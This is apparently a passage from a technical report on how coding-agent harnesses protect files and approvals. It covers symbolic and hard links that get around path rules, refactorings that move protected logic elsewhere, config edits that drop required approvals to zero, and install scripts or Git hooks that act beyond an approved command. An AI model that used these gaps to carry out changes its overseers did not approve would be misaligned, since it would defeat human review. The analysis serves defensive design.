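The mailing-list arguments were about mechanisms. In *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems*, Chen, Li and Mao (2009) instead measured the policies that Linux distributions shipped, reasoning that few people change them. Their program, VulSAN, collected a system's files, users, running services and security rules, then computed which programs an attacker would have to take over to reach a given goal. They counted only minimal attack paths, which no longer reach the goal if any program is removed.

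In the main test, the attacker could reach the machine only over the network and wanted to load a module into the kernel, which gives complete control. With neither AppArmor nor SELinux, the server edition of Ubuntu 8.04 had seven attack paths that needed just one program. These are the results with the security modules switched on:

| System | Attack paths through one program | Attack paths through two programs |
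|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 8.04 with AppArmor | 3 | 34 |
| Ubuntu 8.04 with SELinux | 6 | 97 |
| Fedora 8 with SELinux | 1 | 13 |

On Ubuntu, the path-based system, AppArmor, did better than SELinux, and every attack path that remained under AppArmor also remained under SELinux. This was because Ubuntu's SELinux policy put meaningful limits on only one of the seven network services that ran with full privileges, while its AppArmor profiles covered more of them. Fedora's SELinux policy left far fewer attack paths than Ubuntu's, even though both used the same mechanism. That comparison treats all programs as equally hard to break into, which they aren't, and Fedora and Ubuntu each had some attack paths that the other lacked.

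The study doesn't settle the dispute about names and labels, because its attacks involved taking over programs and it did not test whether links could get past AppArmor. It does show that a theoretically weaker mechanism can protect more if its rules cover more. Cowan oversaw the paper's final revisions for the conference, according to its acknowledgements.

Both modules did badly in another test, in which the attacker left a harmful program on the disk and waited for a user to run it. The attacker could do this by taking over any one of the network services. Neither module tracked where a file came from, so the program ran without restrictions once the user started it. A coding agent in a sandbox poses a similar problem when it writes a script that a developer later runs outside the sandbox.

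### When the kernel resolves the path for an agent

AppArmor and SELinux need an administrator to set them up. Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets an ordinary program restrict itself and everything it starts, which suits a harness about to run a command for a model. On Linux, OpenAI's coding agent has used Landlock, and Claude Code has used bubblewrap, a tool that gives a command its own arrangement of mounted folders. Both agents have used Apple's Seatbelt on macOS.

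Landlock attaches a folder's access rule to its inode instead of comparing path text. To permit access to a folder, the harness opens it and passes the file descriptor to the kernel. The rule stays with the folder if someone renames it. When a command later opens a file, the kernel resolves the path, including any symbolic links, and then checks for rules that permit the access, starting at the file and moving up through its parent folders. A symbolic link from `docs/` to a forbidden folder doesn't grant access, because the check starts at the file's real location.

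Landlock checks a file's parent folders, starting from the folder entry that the command used, so a hard link that already exists in a permitted folder gives access to a file whose other name is in a forbidden one. Landlock limits new links of this kind by refusing to link or move a file into a folder where a program would gain rights over it.

With bubblewrap, the harness can mount auth/ as read-only and the rest of the repository as writable. The kernel then blocks writes through symbolic links into auth/, because they lead to the read-only mount. It also prevents programs from creating hard links from one mount to another. But if a file in auth/ already had a hard link in the writable part of the repository before the sandbox started, programs can still write to the file through that link, as under Landlock.

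The kernel's check covers the payroll test suite as well as the agent's own commands, and there is no second lookup for anyone to interfere with. But the owner may have to write the rule differently, because Landlock's original design doesn't allow exceptions, and permission for a folder covers everything inside it. To allow "the whole repository except auth/", the owner has to list all the other folders, and somebody has to update the list when a new one appears.

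### The record of Node.js

Programming-language runtimes have also tried path rules, and their security notices show how those rules have failed. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a permission option that lets a program read and write only in locations the user lists at startup. The runtime makes this check in the same process as the restricted code, so each function that touches a file has to include it. Deno, a rival runtime, restricts file access by default.

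The Node.js project's *Security Releases* notices of 13 January, 24 March, 18 June and 29 July 2026 contain twelve flaws in this permission model, three in each. By cause, they are:

| Cause | Flaws | Severity according to Node.js |
|---|---|---|
| An operation on files lacked the necessary check | 6 | all low |
| A connection point for local programs lacked the network check | 3 | two medium, one low |
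| The runtime validated the path of a diagnostic report wrongly | 1 | low |
| Symbolic links led out of the permitted folder | 1 | high |
| Permission for one path extended to others with a similar beginning | 1 | high |

Nine of the twelve came from missing checks and would have occurred even if every file had exactly one name. One function changed a file's timestamps without write permission. Another revealed whether a file existed and where a link led. A 2024 fix added a check to two functions but missed their versions in a newer programming style, and Node.js didn't correct those until March 2026.

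The two flaws rated high both involve names. In the January case, a program with access only to its current folder could combine folders and symbolic links to read and write elsewhere. The US government's vulnerability database classifies this flaw as "Authentication Bypass by Alternate Name" (*CVE-2025-55130*, 2026). According to the Node.js release notes, the fix requires a program to have full read and write permission before it can use the symbolic link functions. Like the remedy from the Kernel Summit, this limits who can make an alias, but it also takes a useful function away from restricted programs.

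An earlier series of flaws in Node.js shows how hard it is to catch every form of a path, since three forms led to the same file and each needed its own fix. *Tuesday June 20 2023 Security Releases* (2023) reported that a program could use ".." in a path to get out of its permitted folders. Node.js also accepts paths as a Buffer, a block of raw bytes, and the check for ordinary text did not cover those. After the project fixed this too, *October 2023 Security Releases* (2023) reported that the same path still got through in a third data type.

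The causes of the reported Node.js flaws are more informative than their number, which depends on how hard people look and can't show that Node.js is worse than a harness with no reported flaws. Like Node.js, a harness keeps its rules in one place and has many tools that must each apply them. A kernel sandbox checks access behind the tools, so a missing check in one tool matters less.

### Symbolic links in Zed

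Zed's agent had a similar problem with symbolic links. A project can contain a link to a folder outside it, and a path through that link looks like any other path in the project. *Prompt for permission for symlinks outside the project* (Brandt) changed the agent's file tools to resolve links first. If the real target is outside the project, Zed shows the user its location and asks for permission. The user can approve or refuse that one access but can't allow it permanently. A deny rule still blocks the call without a prompt.

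The tools for reading, editing, copying, moving and deleting each needed the change, so it added more than 4,000 lines, many of them tests. It also leaves a gap for links that stay inside the project. When copying files or creating folders, Zed compares its rules with the path the model requested, before resolving any links. If `docs/current` links to `auth`, a rule for `auth/` does not match `docs/current`, and the new prompt does not appear either, because the target is within the project.

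Reports from July 2026 describe how links can mislead people answering coding agents' approval prompts. If a prompt shows only the requested path, the maintainer cannot tell which file will change.

### What can be repaired

The simplest fix is for the harness to resolve the path fully, including symbolic links and letter case, and compare the result with the rules. It should show the resolved path in its prompts, as Zed does for targets outside the project. Resolving the path catches symbolic links that exist at the time of the check, but not hard links. If the harness then opens the file by its path, that path may point to a different file than the one it checked.

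To close the gap, the harness can open the project folder once, keep its file descriptor, and open every file relative to it. On Linux, the `openat2` system call can make the kernel refuse, during the lookup itself, any path that leaves the starting folder or any path that contains a symbolic link. Refusing all symbolic links is stricter but breaks projects that use them for good reasons.

The harness can also open the file first, check the opened object, and then read or write through the same descriptor. It can recognise a protected file under any name, including a hard link, by comparing inode numbers. But it has to rebuild its list of protected inodes whenever git or an editor replaces a file, which is the difficulty Torvalds described. For edits that replace a file, the harness should therefore also keep the folder open and do the rename inside it.

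Linux can also stop users from making hard links to files they neither own nor have permission to write to. This protects system files from an agent, but not the payroll repository, because the agent runs as the developer, who owns everything under auth/.

With these repairs, a rule for auth/policy.py applies to the file that the payroll system loads, whatever name the agent uses for it. The repairs do not extend the rule to common/roles.py, which is a separate file with its own inode and no alias under auth/. Even with perfect path resolution, the agent's change to the shared parser in common/roles.py would not have needed approval.

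## How can protected behaviour change while the protected file does not?

The shared parser is only one way in which ordinary maintenance can carry part of a payment decision out of auth/.

### Four ordinary restructurings

Four common kinds of restructuring can allow the payroll system's protected behaviour to change while the protected file stays the same. None of them changes a payment decision on the day the agent restructures the code.

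The agent has already moved the role parser from auth/policy.py into a helper file, common/roles.py. The maintainer had to approve that move because it changed auth/policy.py, but later changes to the parser don't need approval.

Now suppose the team asks the agent to move policy.py to a folder called access/. Because other parts of the system still import it from the old location, the agent leaves a compatibility shim there, a one-line auth/policy.py that passes everything through from access/policy.py. The rule still covers auth/policy.py, but that file no longer contains the policy logic and nobody will need to edit it again. If the agent instead moves all 12 files and updates every import, the rule matches no files. Developers have little reason to make a harness report this, because a pattern that matches nothing now may match a file created later.

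A value can also move into configuration. Suppose auth/policy.py sets 10,000 as the amount above which a payment needs a second approver. The finance department changes this amount twice a year and doesn't want to wait for a developer, so the agent moves it to config/roles.yml, next to the role limits. Payment approval depends on the same files as before, but more of it is now determined outside auth/. Someone could later add three zeros to the amount in a one-line edit to a file that contains no code, and almost no payment would need a second approver.

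Finally, a script outside the protected directory can generate a file inside it. Suppose the payroll system starts slowly because it parses config/roles.yml each time. The agent writes a script, tools/make_limits.py, which turns the limits into Python code and saves it as auth/limits.py whenever someone builds the system. This time the file that sets the limits is under auth/, but people change it by editing the script or its input, which are both outside auth/. If the team stores generated files in the repository, a new limit appears at the merge as an edit to auth/limits.py and needs approval. Many teams leave generated files out to keep the history readable, and then a new limit reaches the code host without any change under auth/.

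In all four cases the agent has to edit auth/policy.py once, so a maintainer gets one chance to object. A maintainer who asks where the logic is going can extend the rule to the new location. But an approval prompt for an edit under auth/ does not tell the maintainer to check this, and the code it shows is correct.

### What Git knows about a rename

Git does not record renames, so an access rule cannot use a rename record to follow a file to its new name. Each commit saves a snapshot of all files in the repository, and Git works out afterwards which files probably moved. According to Git's manual, rename detection looks for a file that disappeared between two snapshots and a new file with similar contents. By default, Git treats them as one renamed file if they are at least about 50% similar, but users can change this threshold.

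When many files move at once, Git first pairs files with identical contents. It then looks for files that kept their name but changed folder, and requires slightly more similarity for these matches. Finally, it compares all remaining deleted files with all remaining new ones and picks the best matches.

This procedure handles a plain move from auth/policy.py to access/policy.py, but it fails on small variations. If the agent moves the file and rewrites most of it in the same commit, Git reports a deletion and an unrelated new file. Moving the file in one commit and rewriting it in the next would let Git detect the rename, unless the team combines an agent's commits into one before merging, as many do. The compatibility shim also hides the move, because auth/policy.py still exists and Git by default doesn't treat an existing file as the source of a rename. A reviewer sees one file lose nearly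 all its lines and another appear. Git has an option that treats such a complete rewrite as a deletion plus a new file, which makes the match possible again, but it is off by default.

Rename detection is even less useful for tracking a helper extracted from a larger file. Git can also look for copies on request, but it compares whole files, so a 30-line parser taken from a 300-line module is too unlike the module to count as either a rename or a copy. Git also reports neither when a number moves into an existing configuration file.

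Git can also report a rename that didn't happen. LornaJane's *git renames are not renames* calls the 50% threshold "a bit of a blunt instrument" and describes reorganising a repository in which every project folder holds similar, mostly boilerplate files. When files are nearly identical, Git may match the wrong ones. The settings are also local to each user's copy of Git, so one reviewer may see a rename where another sees a new file.

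Since June 2022, GitHub has continued a file's history across a move if half of the contents stay the same, according to its announcement *View commit history across file renames and moves* (2022). This guess helps a reviewer see where a file came from, but it is a weak basis for an access rule, because whether the file stayed protected would depend on how much of it someone rewrote while moving it.

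### How often agents restructure code

The payroll owner's problem matters because coding agents often restructure code. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, searched 14,998 commits by coding agents in 1,613 open-source Java projects with a tool that recognises 103 kinds of refactoring. The tool found refactoring in 5,789 of the commits, or 39%. In 26.1% of all commits, it found refactoring and the commit message contained a phrase that the study took as a sign of intent to refactor. That second figure is generous, since the phrases include words as common as "add" and "fix".

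Of the refactoring operations, 36.6% were in commits whose messages matched none of those phrases. A maintainer who uses commit messages to choose which changes to check for moved code would miss these operations.

Most of these operations don't affect what a path rule protects. The two most common in the commits with stated intent were renaming a variable and changing a variable's type, which leave the logic where it is. Moving a class, which in Java usually means moving its file, made up 5.3% of operations and occurred in 136 of the 3,907 commits. Almost a third of those moves were in five commits. So agents seldom move whole modules, but they may move many at once when they do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote 89% of the commits in the sample, and other agents may behave differently.

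Studies comparing agents with human developers reach opposite results. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified 213 merged pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025, and 221 that developers in the same projects made without it. Refactoring was a purpose of 24.9% of the agent's pull requests and 14.9% of the others. The agent's pull requests also combined several purposes more often (39.9% against 12.2%), which makes a relocated check harder to spot in them.

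*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents refactored less often than people. The study examined 3,691 patches that agents wrote to fix bugs or add features in Java projects, where nobody had requested refactoring. Agents refactored in 21.43% of the patches, while people refactored in 36.72% of their solutions to the same problems. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These findings are compatible with those of Watanabe and colleagues, who measured what developers chose to use an agent for, while Tian and colleagues measured what agents added on their own.

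Individual changes can also be far larger than the average. In one project that Tian and colleagues describe, the issue was to remove three lines of dead code, but the agent made 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. If one of those files had been under auth/, a path rule would have required a maintainer to approve the edit to that file, but would not have shown which of the other 88 files now affected it.

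Newer models still restructure code readily when someone asks. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave Codex and Claude Code 60 small, already clean Java programs and had a simulated user ask for more refactoring ten times in a row. Across five models and 3,000 requests, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times. Every model resumed editing after it had stopped. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, so the rate isn't typical, although the pattern also appeared in a few large open-source projects.

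In the study, complexity and other quality scores improved mostly after the first request and then levelled off, but coupling, the number of other classes a class is tied to, kept rising. This matters for path rules because the more classes a protected class relies on, the more files can change what it does.

### The authority set

Identifying what a rule misses requires a definition of what it should cover, and Hossen (2026) gives one for approvals in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*. When a person approves a deployment or a command, the approval usually names one file, such as a script, which Hossen calls the entrypoint. The run then reads other files that the entrypoint leads to, called delegated files.

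Let R be the state of a repository and t a task, meaning a command with its parameters. The authority set A(R, t) contains the entrypoint and every file in R reachable from it through references, such as a script it calls or a settings file it loads. Because the set is defined by references, a particular run may read only some of its files. When compiling actual sets, Hossen kept only files that determine what the run deploys, publishes or decides.

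Hossen applies two conditions to the set of files that an approval covers, and they work equally well for the protected set P of a path rule:

- P is sound if it contains the whole authority set: A(R, t) ⊆ P.
- P is exact if it contains the authority set and nothing else: A(R, t) = P.

If P is sound and no file in it has changed, every repository file the run reads is unchanged. Any change in the outcome must therefore come from outside the repository, for example from a package registry, a cloud service or user input. However, a file in the authority set can change without affecting the outcome, as when someone corrects a comment, so even an exact set leads to some needless approvals.

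For the payroll system, let t be the task of installing the libraries and deciding a payment. After the first refactoring,

A(R, t) = {auth/policy.py, common/roles.py, config/roles.yml, requirements.lock}.

The owner's rule covers only one of these four files, so it isn't sound. It isn't exact either, because the other 11 files under auth/ have no part in the payment decision.

Under this definition, refactoring causes trouble for path rules because it must preserve the outcome of t but need not preserve A(R, t). When the agent created common/roles.py, A(R, t) grew from three files to four. A rule that is sound when its owner writes it can therefore become unsound through a change that is correct by every usual standard.

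Some tools load everything in a folder, so adding a file can change behaviour even though every existing file stays the same. Path rules have an advantage over a list of files here, because a pattern such as `auth/**` automatically covers the new file. Hossen has to add a special kind of entry for folders to get the same effect.

### Binding one file, a set, a manifest or a commit

A path rule holds an edit before it happens. An approval can also be tied to the contents of files, so that it lapses if they change. The approval record stores a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and a checker recomputes the digest before the run. If the two digests differ, the file has changed since the approval. Hossen calls this binding the file and compares four ways to do it.

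| What the approval binds | Sound | Exact | For the payroll decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | if the run reads only that file | in the same case | misses three of the four files |
| A set of files | if the set contains the authority set | if the two are equal | covers all four, if someone names them |
| A manifest, a file that lists other files and their digests | if the list contains the authority set | if the two are equal | covers all four, if the manifest lists them |
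| A commit | always | only if the run reads every file | covers all four and about 400 others |

For a set of files, the checker sorts the paths, writes each path next to its file's digest, and computes one digest of the resulting list. A change to any file in the set changes that final digest. A manifest, such as a lockfile, works in a similar way, but it is a file in the repository that people can read and review.

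Binding an approval to a commit is the safest choice when a run can use exactly the version that someone approved, and Hossen recommends it for such runs. The approver doesn't have to know which files matter. But this doesn't work for an approval that should last while the project changes. If a developer tells an agent that it may always run the deployment command, the binding would end that permission at the next commit, even if that commit only corrected the holiday planner.

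A standing permission need not be tied to any file. According to Hossen, the allow rules in Claude Code and Codex match the text of a command, so the command stays permitted whatever happens to the files it uses.

### How often the decisive change is in another file

To measure how often this matters in practice, Hossen searched GitHub for workflows, policies and similar files that delegate work to other files, and found 141 candidates. Hossen drew up authority sets for 30 of them and checked every reference. Only 8 sets were right at the first attempt. Another 12 needed correction, and Hossen dropped the remaining 10, seven of them because the set could not be completed. The final 20 cases each come from a different public repository, and their authority sets contain between 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5.

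Hossen then checked up to 500 commits from each repository's history, 5,251 in all, and recorded which changed the entrypoint and which changed any file in the authority set. Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the run reads. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the entrypoint stayed the same, so a check on the entrypoint alone would have missed them. The 296 commits were ordinary development work, not attacks, and occurred in 15 of the 20 repositories.

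The share varied widely with the kind of file that the entrypoint relied on.

| What the delegated files do | Commits | Changed a file the run reads | Left the entrypoint unchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set what a release deploys, and where | 1,054 | 184 | 145 | 79% |
| Define what goes into a package | 727 | 81 | 46 | 57% |
| Set cloud or cluster permissions | 1,571 | 102 | 56 | 55% |
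| Supply data or further rules to a policy | 1,034 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Carry out steps of a workflow | 277 | 131 | 41 | 31% |
| Come from a generator | 588 | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| All | 5,251 | 542 | 296 | 55% |

The low figure for generated files fits the payroll example. In these repositories, the team stores the generator's output with the generator, so the two nearly always change together and a check on one detects a change to the other. The figure for deployments is high because the workflow that starts a release rarely changes, while people often adjust the settings it loads.

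The total depends heavily on a few projects. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and one of them, which deploys cloud resources, accounts for 130. Without it, the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples of 20 from the same repositories, which gave a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. In the 13 repositories with at least ten relevant commits, the share ranged from 0% to 92%. The evidence suggests that such changes are common in projects of this kind, but it doesn't establish the rate for any particular project.

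A standing approval that binds the whole authority set would have lapsed at 542 of the 5,251 commits, about one in ten, compared with 246 if it bound only the entrypoint. The 296 additional approval requests come from exactly the changes that the narrower check misses. The rate again varies widely, from about one commit in fifty for the policy cases to almost one in two for the workflow steps. An owner of a project like the latter would have to reapprove so often that binding the approval to the commit might be simpler.

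Hossen showed what a missed change can do in two demonstrations on local copies, so no real system was affected. One repository has a policy that sets how many people must approve a risky change. The policy's code is in one file and its thresholds are in another, just as the payroll system keeps its limits in config/roles.yml. Hossen changed one line in the threshold file, lowering the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from 1 to 0. A check on the policy file still passed because that file matched the approved version.

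The other repository uses Terraform, which creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. A few lines added to one of these files let a role write to a storage area that it could previously only read. The approved workflow only starts Terraform and does not contain that permission. The check on the workflow accepted this change too, but a check on the full authority set rejected both changes.

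Hossen searched for files that delegate, so the study can't be used to estimate what proportion of approved files delegate. Most of the entrypoints in the study are automated workflows and a few are policies, while the payroll decision is part of an application. Files in an application refer to each other through function calls and imports, and there may be many more of these references.

The counts also include every change to a file's bytes, whether or not it affects outcomes. Someone who tidied a comment in a deployment file contributed to the 296 as much as someone who widened a permission. Hossen also applied each repository's latest authority set to its entire history, matching files by their latest names. The count therefore leaves out changes made to a delegated file under an earlier name. It also includes changes made to a file before it joined the authority set, when the run did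 not yet read it. The first error lowers the count and the second raises it, and the study doesn't measure either.

### Can an agent name the set?

In June 2026, Hossen tested whether a coding agent that has just restructured some code can list the files that now matter. The test used Codex, running GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent received part of a repository and a file under review, and had to write an approval record. There were four tasks: a Terraform deployment, a deployment with Helm, a similar tool, a policy decision, and a control in which the entrypoint was the only decisive file. Each agent did each task eight times for each record format.

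The record's format greatly affected how much it covered. When the record had room for only one file, all 128 records named the entrypoint with a correct digest. For the two deployments, this bound 1 of 43 decisive files. In half of those runs, the agent was also asked to describe the other files in an accompanying summary, but a checker enforces only the record, which still named one file.

The agents did much better when the record could hold a set of files. After Hossen excluded two runs in which an agent had found a reference list, 59 of the remaining 62 records covered every decisive file available to the agent. Of these, 24 were exact and 35 included extra files, mostly because the agent had bound a whole folder. Extra files cause some needless approvals but leave no gap in protection.

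The Terraform task gave less reassuring results. In 16 runs from identical files and instructions, the agents bound five different sets of files. Codex named the right 43 files in all eight of its runs. Claude Code produced four different sets in its eight runs. Two of its records each bound five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, although the accompanying summaries mentioned that the workflow uses Terraform. Under either record, anyone could have changed every permission in the deployment without triggering a new approval.

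The two bad records looked like the others, with the right format and a correct digest. Only 1 of the 62 digests was wrong, so the agents' difficulty was deciding which files belonged in the set. Recomputing a digest can confirm that certain files are unchanged, but not that they are the right files.

Agents were no better at signalling when one file wasn't enough. Given a format that let them say so, they did in 44 of 48 runs on the tasks with several decisive files. They also did in 15 of 16 runs on the control, where one file was enough, so the flag did not help tell the two cases apart.

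Four tasks and two models are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and newer models may make fewer omissions. But the study shows that an agent's list can differ from one run to the next, so one correct list is poor evidence that the next will be correct. Hossen concludes that the list should come from a source the checker can verify, with the agent's version treated only as a proposal.

### How far dependence spreads inside a program

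Hossen's authority sets are small enough for a person to review. Research on program slicing shows that the equivalent sets in application code may be too large for that. A program slice is what remains after an analysis removes everything that doesn't affect a chosen computation. Gallagher and Binkley, in *Program Slicing*, call that computation the slicing criterion and note that the slice can run as a program by itself. For the payroll system, the criterion could be the line in auth/policy.py that returns "approved" or "refused". The slice would then contain every statement that can influence that line, whichever file it is in.

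*An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) reports the sizes of all slices in 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. With the most precise method, the average slice contained just under a third of the program, so about a third of the program could affect what happens at a typical line of code.

Methods that need less computation produced larger slices. Slices were 50% larger when the analysis didn't track which call a function returns to. Slices made of whole functions instead of single statements were 33% larger, averaging a little over 40% of the program. A path rule is coarser still, because it has to cover a whole file even if only one statement in it matters.

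A third of the payroll system's 400 files is about 133. Suppose an agent's typical task changes three files, and every file is equally likely to be changed. The current rule protects 12 files, so the chance that a task touches at least one of them is 1 − (388/400)³, or about 9%. With 133 protected files, the chance would be 1 − (267/400)³, or about 70%. These figures are rough because real changes cluster in related files. But an owner who was prompted on two of every three tasks, instead of one in eleven, would probably start approving the changes without reading them.

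The average slice may overstate the problem for a payment check. The study included slices from every point in each program, and a decision that uses little besides a role and an amount may depend on much less than a third of the program. The analysis also includes every influence it cannot rule out, including some that never occur when the program runs. The programs date from 2007 or earlier, and code with a different structure could give different results.

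In other respects, a slice leaves out things that need protection. It includes only the program's own statements, so the payroll owner would have to add config/roles.yml and requirements.lock.

Soundness and convenience therefore conflict much more in application code than in the deployments Hossen studied. With five files to protect, an owner can cover them all and read every request. If the authority set is a third of the program, a sound rule would delay most of the agent's work, so the owner will probably protect a smaller set and accept that the rule will miss some changes in behaviour.

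## What do dependencies and build tools change that a file rule does not see?

Of the four files behind a payroll decision, only requirements.lock points to code outside the repository. Suppose someone wrote an approver's limit in config/roles.yml as 010000, with a leading zero to line up a column. The parsing library follows YAML 1.1, where a leading zero marks a base-eight number, so it reads the limit as 4,096. If an agent updates the library to a release that follows YAML 1.2, the limit becomes 10,000. The agent has changed only the library's entry in the lockfile, which the rule for auth/ doesn't cover.

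### From the manifest to the installed code

Dependencies are packages of other people's code that a project uses. Developers list the ones they use directly in a manifest, such as package.json for JavaScript or pyproject.toml for Python. A package manager reads the manifest, chooses versions and downloads the packages from a registry, a shared store such as Python's PyPI. Those packages can have their own dependencies, which the project also needs and which are called its transitive dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) notes that JavaScript projects commonly have orders of magnitude more transitive dependencies than direct ones.

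A manifest can pin a dependency to one version or allow a range. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, writes ranges by default. For example, `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. Publishers are supposed to increase the first number whenever a release breaks existing programs, so a range should bring in only fixes and new features. Even so, the same manifest can install different code on different days without anyone changing a file in the project.

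A lockfile prevents this. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a file that the package manager generates and that developers are not meant to edit. It records the chosen version of every direct and transitive dependency. npm's lockfile also records where each package came from and a hash of its contents, so a later installation can check that it received the same bytes. But one new line in a manifest can add hundreds of generated lines to the lockfile, and limited readability was among the problems raised in the paper's interviews with 15 developers.

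Installing a package can also run code. An npm package can declare install scripts, which run before, during or after installation, often to compile part of the package. When Python's installer builds a package from source, it runs a build program that the package specifies. Rust's package manager also compiles and runs build scripts that packages supply. Like the payroll test suite described earlier, any of this code could rewrite auth/policy.py without triggering the ask rule.

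### One approved installation

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, traced an installation in the repository of Vite, a tool for building web applications. A coding agent asked to run the install command of pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, with an option that forbids changes to the lockfile. The approval record contained exactly that command. pnpm's normal sequence from there is:

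1. It reads the manifest and the lockfile, and stops if they disagree.
2. It downloads any packages that are not already on the machine and checks them against the hashes in the lockfile.
3. It puts the packages in a folder called node_modules, along with a file describing what it installed.
4. It runs the install scripts of those dependencies that the project's settings allow.
5. It runs the project's own postinstall script. In Vite, this starts simple-git-hooks, a tool that sets up commands for Git to run at certain moments, such as before each commit.

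Zhang and colleagues found simple-git-hooks in the run's transcript and found the new file in node_modules. The maintainer had approved one line of text, which mentioned neither. Git hooks set up this way also keep running at commits made long after the approval.

### What the approval record leaves out

Zhang and colleagues call this approval laundering. The record names the approved command truthfully but omits some effects of what the command starts. Let p be the approval record for a command a, and let Rep(p) be the set of effects that the record names. Let C(a) be all the runs that the command can lead to, given the project's files and the installed tools at the time of approval, and let Eff(τ) be the effects of one such run τ. The record covers the command if

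Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(p) for every τ in C(a).

This means the record names every effect the command can have. A single run with an unnamed effect disproves this, but a run without one doesn't prove it, because another run might behave differently. A record that listed every conceivable effect would always pass, so the study also measured how many of the named effects occurred.

The study distinguishes six kinds of effect: running a process, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container, and calling a tool through MCP. The Vite record listed only the process, but the run also changed files. A developer would expect that, since every installation writes files. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared three levels of information: the record alone, the record plus what commands of that type generally do, and both plus the project's metadata, such as the scripts in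 package.json. The table shows how many records still omitted at least one observed effect at each level.

| Source of the approval and its execution | Pairs | Record alone | With command knowledge | With metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built test cases | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Control runs in several harnesses | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

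The total of 40 in 111 doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday work, because the researchers built most of the test cases to trigger such effects and used the control runs to check that their recording method didn't create gaps of its own. The real projects are more informative, though there are only eight. In Python, Rust and Docker builds, knowing the type of command was enough to recover every omitted effect. The two remaining real cases were MCP calls that also used the network, which a 123-byte configuration file would have revealed in advance.

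The researchers then tested whether a program could predict a command's effects before it ran. They chose 18 workflows from 18 repositories that they had not used before, and fixed all predictions in advance. In the 17 workflows that ran, the program predicted an average of 92.6% of the actual effects (recall), compared with 77.0% for predictions from the command alone. Precision, the share of predicted effects that occurred, was 94.1% for both. Adding the program's predictions to the approval record cut the number of missing effects from 10 to 3.

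To get this improvement, the maintainer would have to answer many extra prompts. A policy based on these predictions required another approval in 17 of the 18 workflows. In 9 of the 17 workflows that ran, there were no effects beyond those one would expect from the command alone.

The six labels are also coarse. "File" covers both a cache entry and auth/policy.py, so the payroll maintainer could get a complete record and still not know whether the installation had changed the payment rules. The new limit of 10,000 wouldn't appear in the record either, because it takes effect only when the payroll system later runs.

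Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any policy can do with such a record. Suppose two runs give the policy identical information, but it should allow one and refuse the other. The policy will allow each with the same probability x, so it is right about the harmless run with probability x and right about the harmful one with probability at most 1 − x. These can't both be 1, so no policy, even a randomized one, can be certain to get both right.

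For example, an agent may request `npm install` in two projects. In one, the postinstall script prints a message, while in the other an attacker has changed the script so that it also writes files. The approved text is the same in both cases. The proof is short, but it rules out many attempted repairs. No path pattern for requirements.lock can let a good library version through and stop a bad one. The owner has to give the policy more information or treat both versions the same way, for instance by holding every change to the file.

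### Where approval and execution come apart

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft by a different author, uses the term more broadly and divides the failures into six classes. Wang set up each class in Claude Code and ran it about 20 times, without giving the model any malicious instructions.

| Class | What went beyond the approval | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a script that read a file outside the expected scope | 20 of 20 |
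| Argument | A Git hook added an extra edit to an approved commit | 9 of 20 |
| Temporal | A rule standing for an earlier session's approval applied in a new session | 20 of 20 |
| Tool | An approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 |
| Tool | The agent tried to use a shell command in place of an approved web tool | 0 of 19 |
| Delegation | A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 |
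| Semantic | The description of a command didn't mention the file it touched | 2 of 20 |

These rates measure how often Claude Code stopped the failure once Wang had created the conditions for it, not how often such conditions arise. They also depend on Wang's reading of what each approval permits. Someone who approves a test command might reasonably expect it to run whatever the project's test script contains.

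In the scope cases and most of the argument cases, the harness ran exactly the text that the user had approved, and a package script or a Git hook carried out the additional actions. The model may not notice these actions either. In one run with a substituted program, the model declined to write to a file because it had permission only to read, but a read command that it considered safe had already written to the file as a side effect.

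Wang also built a defence that ties each approval to a particular agent, session and tool, among other details. When Wang replayed the recorded runs with this defence, it stopped all the delegation and temporal failures, but none of the scope failures and only one of the nine argument failures. This is what we would expect from the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because the details the defence compares are the same whether or not a hook adds something to the commit.

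### event-stream and xz Utils

Attackers have already exploited these gaps in human-reviewed projects, including event-stream and XZ Utils, which *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* lists among the classic supply-chain incidents.

event-stream is a JavaScript library for handling streams of data, and in 2018 it had more than a million downloads a week. Its creator had stopped using it and gave publishing rights to a volunteer who offered to maintain it. In September 2018 the new maintainer released a version with an additional dependency, a small package called flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. In October, a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with hidden code designed to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet application, Copay. The range in event-stream's manifest included this version, so new installations fetched it even though event-stream itself had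 not changed.

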